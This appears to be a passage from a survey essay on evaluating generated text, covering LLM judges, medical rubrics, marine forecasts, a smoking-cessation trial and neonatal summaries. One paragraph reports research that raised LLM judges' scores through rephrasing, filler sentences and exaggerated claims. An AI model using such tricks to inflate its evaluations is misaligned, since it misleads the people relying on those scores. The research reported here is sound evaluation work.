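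Agreement is lower on longer texts. In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed generated judgments in 50 appeal cases. The rank correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.77 for consistency of the verdict but only 0.45 for consistency of the facts. Factual consistency matters most in data-to-text.

The closest comparison between scoring with and without a reference comes from translation. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes three versions of a trained Google metric: one that uses only the original text, one that uses only the reference, and a hybrid that accepts either or both. The reference-only version slightly outperformed the hybrid. According to *In the Blind* (2026), metrics that use references, including simple string-matching ones, were also among the best at predicting human judgments in the 2025 round of WMT, the annual translation evaluation.

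This happened even though the references were no longer the best translations. *REBEAL* (2026) ranks them alongside the programs by the errors that annotators had marked in earlier WMT rounds. The human reference came first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in 2024 the references came second, sixth, eighth and ninth. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one error.

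So a flawed reference can still help a metric. This is probably because a translator must convey what the original says, so even an awkward translation shows what the text should mean. A forecaster's text also reflects a choice of which events to mention, and a judge that sees it may mark down a program that chose differently but equally well. None of these studies tested the same judge with and without a reference on data-to-text, so the size of that effect is unknown. Ito and colleagues find mixed evidence across all kinds of generated text. Some earlier studies found reference-free metrics weaker, but more recent ones found them better when references were few or poor.

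Judges also have biases, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises several. When a judge compares two texts, the order in which it sees them can affect the result. Judges recognise and favour text that they generated themselves, and later work suggests that they favour familiar text in general. *LEXam* (2025), which tests models on law exams, adds that a judge may favour other models from the same family. Ito and colleagues note that judges tend to score longer texts higher, that small changes to the instructions can change the result, and that companies' frequent model updates make results hard to reproduce.

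A judge's preference for a familiar style is part of B, the error in the earlier model of scores that more test inputs do not reduce. Running the judge repeatedly doesn't reveal this bias, because it can be the same every time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's. In another study, a group of small judges from different model families matched human raters better than one large judge did, which suggests that some of their biases cancel out.

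A reference does not protect a judge against manipulation either. Xu and colleagues could raise the scores given by judges that had references without adding any information to the texts. Their methods included rephrasing a text, adding filler sentences and making every claim more extreme.

### Criteria instead of texts

An expert can list what a good answer should contain instead of writing a model answer. The best-known example is HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues released in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it has 5,000 health conversations, with scoring rubrics that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped create. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and negative ones describe things to avoid. A language model decides which criteria a response meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the highest possible total. Suppose a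 question has criteria worth 8, 7 and 5 points, and one worth −4 for a mistake. A response that meets the 8-point and 5-point criteria but makes the mistake scores (8 + 5 − 4)/20, or 0.45.

A response can meet a criterion in any words, so the choice of "easing" or "decreasing" no longer matters. Extra true information doesn't lower the score either, unless a negative criterion applies to it.

Physicians still disagree about whether a response meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians and found that they disagreed in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one response. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. This gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, far below the figure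 for basketball errors.

GPT-4.1, which does the scoring in HealthBench, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated this check on 3,000 examples and found agreement of 0.707 for the model and 0.681 for the physicians, on a measure where 1 is perfect.

Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in the decisions to differences between physicians and 15.8% to differences between criteria. Most of the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked information, but in only 13% of cases where the medical evidence was uncertain, the same rate as where nothing was uncertain. Clearer questions might remove some disagreement, although unclear questions explained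 only about 3% of the variation.

More specific criteria also seem to make judgments more consistent. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), criteria written for one medical case gave more reproducible rankings than several broad ratings, such as how clearly a doctor explained things. *RubricsTree* (2026) reports that agreement between an automatic judge and six medical experts rose from 0.29 to 0.88 (1 is perfect) when yes-or-no criteria replaced general principles. Judges still disagree when a response implies something without stating it. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians faced the same 82,500 decisions, and their agreement was substantial but uneven. Some of the responses that were hardest to judge were plausible overall but did not spell out, for example, when a patient should seek emergency care.

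These studies are about applying criteria that already exist. Someone also has to write them, and that person makes the same choice of content as the writer of a reference. Most projects have other experts review the result:

- In *PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, a second expert agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.
- *MedDialogRubrics* (2026) keeps a criterion if at least two of three medical experts vote for it.
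- In *Xpertbench* (2026), a language model drafts the criteria from an expert's reference answer and experts then revise them, so the reference text comes back in another form.

Such reviews test whether experts accept a colleague's criteria, which is a much easier test than whether they would have written the same ones. Experts on the Aberdeen projects also varied less when they revised drafts than when they wrote from scratch.

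Criteria written by language models show more clearly how much it matters who writes them. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) had one model write three separate rubrics for each programming task. The rubrics were similar in length, averaging 10.4 to 10.5 criteria each, but the same code's score varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated judgments with the same rubric.

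*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared models' criteria with physicians' criteria for 105 HealthBench questions. The overlap was about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and as low as 0.1 under a strict definition of a match. When a model edited responses to satisfy every criterion in one rubric, their scores under the other barely rose. When responses were edited to fail one rubric, their scores under the other fell substantially. The models and physicians largely agreed on what makes a response bad, but a response could include everything one group asked for and still lack what the other wanted.

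Neither study compares two human experts, who might agree more closely. But both results suggest that rubrics remove most of the variation in wording and move the variation in content into the criteria. The four forecasts for 6 October 2000 show how this could happen in data-to-text. A rubric by meteorologist B would probably require a forecast to mention that the wind becomes variable and drops below 5 knots by midnight, and one by A or C would not, so a program that left this out would lose points only under B's rubric.

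### Whether the text reports the right events

An accuracy check doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't require deciding what the text should have included. Thomson and colleagues point out that a 300-word report can't convey a thousand data points, so every writer must omit most of them. They write that whether the report contains the most useful ones "is not an accuracy issue".

A forecast for 5 October 2000 that consisted only of "SSW 16-20 AT FIRST" would contain no errors, but the crew of an oil rig would not learn from it that the wind would almost die away by midnight. Counting errors per text favours such forecasts, since a program can lower its count by writing less and keeping to simple facts.

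Human writers of basketball reports made an average of 3.25 statements per report that annotators could not check, compared with about one for programs. Thomson and colleagues think this is because the writers drew on first-hand information and knowledge of past games. A program could eliminate every error and still lack these insights, so counting errors alone would miss the difference.

Without a reference, an evaluator can ask an LLM judge whether a text covers the important events. The answer then depends on which events the judge treats as important, and the judge's agreement with human ratings of accuracy is not evidence that its choice suits the reader.

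Error counts also treat all mistakes as equal unless annotators record how serious each one is. If a basketball player has nine rebounds, writing "ten" is worse than writing "eight", because ten may give him a "double-double", a mark of a good all-round game. The forecaster who wrote "20-24" when the model predicted 19 knots had a similar threshold in mind. His text contains an error when checked against the model's data, although he wrote it that way to help the rig staff.

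## Evidence from readers and from systems in use

Task-based evaluation can test whether a choice such as "20-24" helps the rig staff. According to Reiter and Belz, NLG researchers have traditionally seen this as the most meaningful kind of evaluation, especially when they need to convince people in other fields, such as doctors. But it is expensive, so many projects only ask readers which version they prefer.

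### What forecast readers preferred

The Aberdeen group asked regular readers of marine forecasts to compare SumTime's texts with the professionals'. Reiter's lecture slides on the study give the number of participants as 72 in one place and 73 in another. For each of the five forecasters in the corpus, the researchers took the first forecast written after a fixed date and used that day's weather data. Each day had three versions: SumTime's forecast, the professional's, and a hybrid in which SumTime worded the content that the professional had chosen. Participants saw two of the three versions and said which was more appropriate, more accurate and easier to read.

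| Comparison and question | Preferred the program's wording | Preferred the professional's text | No difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SumTime or professional: more appropriate | 43% | 27% | 30% | 0.021 |
| SumTime or professional: more accurate | 51% | 33% | 15% | 0.011 |
| SumTime or professional: easier to read | 41% | 36% | 23% | over 0.1 |
| Hybrid or professional: more appropriate | 38% | 28% | 34% | over 0.1 |
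| Hybrid or professional: more accurate | 45% | 36% | 19% | over 0.1 |
| Hybrid or professional: easier to read | 51% | 17% | 33% | under 0.0001 |

The group had predicted that readers would find SumTime's forecasts more appropriate than the professionals' and the hybrids easier to read. Because there were two hypotheses, each needed a p-value below 0.025, and both met that threshold. The accuracy result also had a p-value below 0.025, but Reiter does not count it as significant because the group had not predicted it. He points out that someone who tries ten variants of a hypothesis with ten statistical tests each should expect a result at p = 0.01 even if there is no real effect.

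The hybrid had the same content as the professional's forecast, so its large lead in readability came from its wording. Reiter and colleagues attribute part of the readers' preference to better word choice. They had built SumTime to avoid words that only a few forecasters used or that forecasters understood differently.

When SumTime also chose the content, its lead in readability almost disappeared. This may be because it reported more events, as it did on 6 October 2000, which makes a forecast longer.

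The study covered only five days of weather, and the researchers did not randomise the order of the questions. It also measured only preferences, not whether participants understood the forecasts correctly. The group later began a study that asked oil rig and other marine staff questions about the weather in a forecast. In the preliminary results, readers made fewer mistakes when SumTime had worded content selected by a person, the combination that readers had found easiest to read.

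### What forecasters changed in the drafts

By 2003 the forecasting company Weathernews was using SumTime to draft 150 forecasts a day. A forecaster corrected the computer model's data, had SumTime write a draft, edited the text and sent it to the client. The Aberdeen group hoped that these edits would be a better standard than a corpus, because they assumed that forecasters would change a draft only where it was wrong or could clearly be improved.

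They compared 2,728 drafts from the summer of 2003, about a million words, with the versions the clients received. Software split the drafts into 73,041 phrases and matched them with phrases in the edited forecasts. It found that 60% were identical and 30% had changed. It could not match the other 10%, usually because the forecaster disagreed with SumTime about which events to report. One forecaster edited a draft like this:

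| SumTime's draft | Forecaster's version |
|---|---|
| SW 20-25 | SW 22-27 |
| backing SSW 28-33 by midday | (deleted) |
| then gradually increasing 34-39 by midnight | gradually increasing SSW 34-39 |

The researchers suggest that the forecaster wanted to give the client one message, that the wind would keep rising, and removed whatever distracted from it. Deleting the middle phrase led to two more edits, because "then" was no longer needed and the new direction had to move to the last phrase. The software counted these as separate changes. The forecaster also deleted "by midnight", the kind of time phrase that some forecasters in the corpus had left out.

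Across all the forecasts, 65% of the changes added or deleted words, 20% replaced a speed or direction, and 15% replaced other words. Some corrected real faults, such as SumTime's overuse of "then". Others were a matter of taste. SumTime always wrote "easing" for a falling wind, which most forecasters accepted but three usually changed to "decreasing".

Individual forecasters edited between 4% and 93% of the phrases. The one who edited 93% was among the most experienced and took pride in well-crafted forecasts. The amount of editing therefore depends heavily on the editor, just as a score based on reference texts depends on who wrote them.

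The edits were still a good measure of how much work the drafts needed. The researchers counted 5 for each word a forecaster added or replaced and 1 for each word deleted. By this count, editing the drafts took 15% of the effort of writing the forecasts by hand. This figure matters to a forecasting company whatever the reasons for the edits. But the edits were a poor guide to what SumTime's developers should fix, because the few that corrected faults were hard to find among the rest. The researchers thought they should have discussed the edits with the forecasters, or first had all the forecasters edit the same drafts to learn each one's habits.

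Even then, an edit would only show what a forecaster thinks readers need, not whether the rig staff understood the edited version better.

### A trial with 2,553 smokers

The STOP team built their program partly on sessions in which experts wrote to smokers, then tested its letters on the outcome that mattered, whether people quit. Reiter, Robertson and colleagues report the trial in *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System*. They recruited smokers from local doctors' patient lists, contacting 7,427 people, of whom 2,553 agreed to take part and filled in the questionnaire. The team randomly assigned these participants to three groups. One received STOP's personalised letter, another received a fixed letter that was essentially STOP's output for a blank questionnaire after some tidying by hand, and the third received only a note thanking them for taking part.

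After six months, 154 people said they had quit. People are not always truthful about smoking, so the team asked all 154 for saliva samples. Laboratory tests confirmed that 89 of the 99 who agreed were non-smokers.

| Group | People | Confirmed as having quit | Share of all | Share of light smokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised letter | 857 | 30 | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Fixed letter | 846 | 37 | 4.4% | 4.9% |
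| No letter | 850 | 22 | 2.6% | 2.7% |

The last column leaves out people who smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, who rarely quit and were most numerous in the personalised group. The difference between the two letters was not significant. A 95% confidence interval for the effect of personalising the letter, calculated from the published counts, runs from 2.7 percentage points worse to 1.0 points better. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but it doesn't prove that personalising did harm. People who received the fixed letter quit more often than those who received no letter, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.047, or 0.069 after adjusting for differences between the groups).

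Six months later, 67% of people who were sent the personalised letter remembered receiving it, compared with 44% for the fixed letter, and 30% had kept it, compared with 19%. An evaluator who had used only these easier measures would have called the personalised letter a success.

The rule that kept practical advice on quitting out of some letters may have made the personalised letters worse. The most common complaint about their content was the lack of such advice. Only about a third of them included it, whereas every fixed letter did. If experts had also left the advice out of their reference letters, STOP would have scored better for omitting it.

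The STOP trial did not directly test experts' own letters, because no group received one. It does show that a program can follow expert knowledge and an established theory and still not help its readers. Reiter, Sripada and Robertson (2003) write that the main problem in both STOP and SumTime was the quality of the knowledge they had gathered.

### Why the letters failed

Reiter, Robertson and colleagues could not tell from the trial why the personalised letters did no better. They consider four explanations:

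- What matters may be that smokers hear from their doctor at all, so the content of the letter has little effect. Brief talks with a doctor help only about 2% of smokers to quit, and letters may not be able to do better.
- Personalising may work only with more information than a four-page multiple-choice questionnaire provides. One mother said in a pilot study that an earlier attempt had failed because of the stress of a child's tantrum.
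- The questionnaire may have been enough, but STOP may have used it badly, for example by leaving out practical advice.
- The letters may have helped some groups that were too small for the trial to show it. Among people who wanted to quit but did not intend to, usually because they thought they couldn't, the quit rate was 60% higher with the personalised letter, but very few people in this group quit.

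A developer would respond to each explanation differently, abandoning the idea if the first were true and rewriting the rules if the third were. The team's small side studies gave clearer guidance than the trial and cost much less. When smokers compared pairs of letters, for example, older people seemed to prefer a more formal style. But these studies were too small to be conclusive, and Reiter and colleagues saw them as a supplement to the trial.

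The STOP trial had to be large because so few people quit smoking. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between quit rates of 3.5% and 4.5%, a trial needs about 6,000 people in each group, seven times as many as STOP had. Three earlier task-based NLG studies had between 10 and 30 participants each. They could be smaller partly because they measured more frequent outcomes, such as the number of mistakes people made following instructions.

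### Decisions in neonatal intensive care

Text can also help people who say they prefer graphs. Law, Freer and colleagues (2005), in *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data*, showed 40 doctors and nurses medical scenarios from a neonatal unit, half as graphs and half as summaries written by two experts. For each scenario, the staff chose from 18 possible actions. They tended to choose more of the appropriate actions when they read the text, and they were no slower, but most of them said they preferred the graphs.

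If the researchers had only asked for preferences, they would have concluded that graphs were better. Reiter and Belz point out that the staff could still have been right, since graphs may have been more useful on a real ward than they were in the experiment.

BT-45, one of the BabyTalk programs, writes this kind of summary from about 45 minutes of a baby's data. van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008), in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, tested it with 35 staff and 24 scenarios from former patients. Each person saw eight scenarios as graphs, eight as summaries by experts and eight as summaries by BT-45, and had up to three minutes for each. The score for a scenario was

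score = share of the appropriate actions chosen − share of the inappropriate actions chosen

For example, someone who chose one of two appropriate actions and two of 13 inappropriate ones scored 1/2 − 2/13, or 0.35. Harmless but unnecessary actions did not affect the score.

| Staff | Graphs | Experts' text | BT-45's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior nurses | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Senior nurses | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
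| Junior doctors | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Senior doctors | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Reiter's slides present the bottom row as percentages of correct decisions, but the figures are averages of this score. The staff did significantly better with the experts' text than with BT-45's text or the graphs, which they used about equally well, but the differences are modest. A test of all three formats together just missed significance when the researchers treated the staff as the sample (p = 0.06), but was clearly significant when they treated the scenarios as the sample (p < 0.005). They could not recruit many more people, because the experiment already included every junior and senior doctor on the unit.

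This result supports using expert texts as a standard, since readers made better decisions with them than with the program's texts. But the experts prepared these summaries much more carefully than forecasters prepare forecasts under time pressure. A consultant and two nurses each summarised every scenario and then agreed on a joint version, and a computer scientist checked it for clinical interpretation.

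The same three clinicians also decided in advance which actions were appropriate for each scenario. They tried to write neutral descriptions, but they may have given more space to facts they thought should guide treatment. A different group of experts might have approved different actions, so a task-based evaluation can depend on a gold standard too.

Some of BT-45's weaknesses were in content selection. It did especially badly when the best choice was to do nothing or to deal with a faulty sensor. BT-45 seldom mentioned noise in the signals because its rules treated noise as unimportant, but the experts sometimes mentioned it to alert staff to a sensor that needed attention. The experts' texts also connected events better. Several participants found BT-45's descriptions "awkward" or "inconsistent" without knowing that a computer had written them.

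### Whether similarity to the experts' text predicted better decisions

Gatt and Portet (2010), in *Textual Properties and Task Based Evaluation*, used the BT-45 experiment to test reference metrics against readers' decisions. They scored each of BT-45's summaries by its similarity to the experts' summary of the same scenario, then checked whether the staff made better decisions from the summaries with higher scores. They left out the three scenarios where the best action was to do nothing, because the way the experiment presented that option may have misled some participants.

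Over the other 21 scenarios, the correlation with the staff's decision scores was 0.33 for ROUGE-4, which counts four-word runs, and −0.03 for ROUGE-SU, which counts single words and pairs of words, and neither was significant. With so few scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the ROUGE-4 correlation runs from −0.12 to 0.67, so a moderate correlation is still possible. When Gatt and Portet put the three scenarios back in, some of the correlations with ROUGE-4 became significant, but only because of one scenario with an unusually high ROUGE-4 score. Gatt and Portet were using the metrics to score individual texts by one program, the use for which reference metrics have always been weakest.

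They also tried a measure of relevance that needs no reference text. A senior consultant linked each event and action in BT-45's database of medical concepts to the body systems it concerns. For example, a fall in blood oxygen and a change to the ventilator both concern breathing. The measure estimates how strongly the events in a text indicate the appropriate actions. It gives more weight to serious events and to actions that staff take often, with frequency based on 43,889 actions recorded on a neonatal unit.

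When a summary scored higher for relevance, a larger share of the actions that staff chose were appropriate. The correlation was 0.70 for BT-45's texts and 0.60 for the experts'. But relevance did not significantly predict the main decision score, which also depends on how many of the appropriate actions staff missed. The measure still relies on experts to say which actions are appropriate.

Two other results suggest that copying more of an expert's content would not have been enough. Staff did worse with BT-45 summaries that mentioned more events, possibly because some of the events were irrelevant. A larger share of the actions staff chose were appropriate when a summary stated more connections between events, such as which came first or what caused what.

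These findings need a new experiment to confirm them. Gatt and Portet (2009) had earlier used a simpler measure of relevance on the same data in *Text content and task performance*, and its correlations with the decision score were about −0.1. They developed the better version after seeing those results. They also compared several properties of the texts with four measures of performance, which makes a few chance correlations likely.

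### Systems in real use

In an experiment away from the ward, doctors cannot see the baby and miss much else that happens there. The BabyTalk team tested another of its programs, BT-Nurse, on a ward, where nurses used its summaries of the previous 12 hours at the start and end of their shifts. Someone first checked each summary for anything that could harm a patient and found nothing to remove. The nurses rated 90% of the summaries understandable, 70% accurate and 60% helpful. They often asked for more content.

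This evaluation took place in real use, but it still relied on ratings. To find out whether the program improves babies' health, a hospital would have to use it for some patients and not others. Reiter and Belz say this would be unethical until there is good evidence that the program works, so researchers need cheaper evaluations before they can justify the most informative one.

Reiter (2025) surveyed the ACL Anthology in *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact* and found that perhaps 0.1% of papers evaluate how a system affects the people who use it. In *Examples of evaluating real-world impact*, Reiter (2025) adds that two-thirds of these describe the evaluation only briefly. A typical one has several pages on metrics and then a paragraph on a live A/B test, in which different users get different versions of the system. The survey covers only this archive, and Reiter's later review notes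 that high-quality trials are appearing in medicine and other fields.

Reiter's main example is a randomised study by Bean and colleagues (2026) of language models as medical assistants for the public. The models did well when the researchers gave them health scenarios directly or had another language model play the user. Results were much worse with human users, partly because, as Reiter explains, people often describe their situation in a confused way.

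If the test questions were already clear and complete, scoring the answers with a reference, a rubric or an LLM judge would not have revealed this problem. The problem therefore affects evaluation without references as much as evaluation with them. Even this study used invented scenarios, and Reiter would prefer tests in which real patients ask about their own health. He cites a 2026 feasibility study of a diagnostic AI system in a primary care clinic as a step in that direction.

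### Costs and limits of testing on readers

The cost of an evaluation depends mostly on how many people it needs and how hard they are to find. The cheapest studies in the table test part of a system in a laboratory or use work that people were already doing.

| Evaluation | What the researchers measured | Cost or time |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | Whether 2,553 smokers quit | £75,000 over 20 months |
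| BT-45 | Treatment choices of 35 staff | About £20,000 over six months |
| SkillSum, reports on literacy tests | How accurately 200 test takers judged their own skills | About £20,000 over six months |
| Descriptions of objects | Whether and how fast people found the right object | Under £1,000 per experiment, excluding data and software |
| SumTime, preferences | Which forecasts 72 or 73 readers preferred | Two months, no outside grant |
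| SumTime, edits | Changes to 2,728 drafts | Mainly the work of analysis |

STOP cost about £30 per smoker, mostly in staff time. More money doesn't always help, because a hospital has a limited number of neonatal doctors and each experiment takes them away from patients.

The result may also apply only to the task the researchers chose. BT-45 might help staff choose an action in three minutes without helping them over a whole shift. Reiter and Belz had no evidence that the results would carry over to real wards. They concede that asking doctors how useful a text is might reveal as much about its medical value as their decision experiment did.

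A task-based evaluation also tests only one version of one program. Reiter thinks that small changes to STOP or BT-45 would probably have changed the results. This is a bigger problem for language models, since companies may replace a model several times in the 20 months the STOP trial took. Between trials, developers still need a quicker measure to check daily changes, and they can only learn how far to trust it by comparing it with results from readers.
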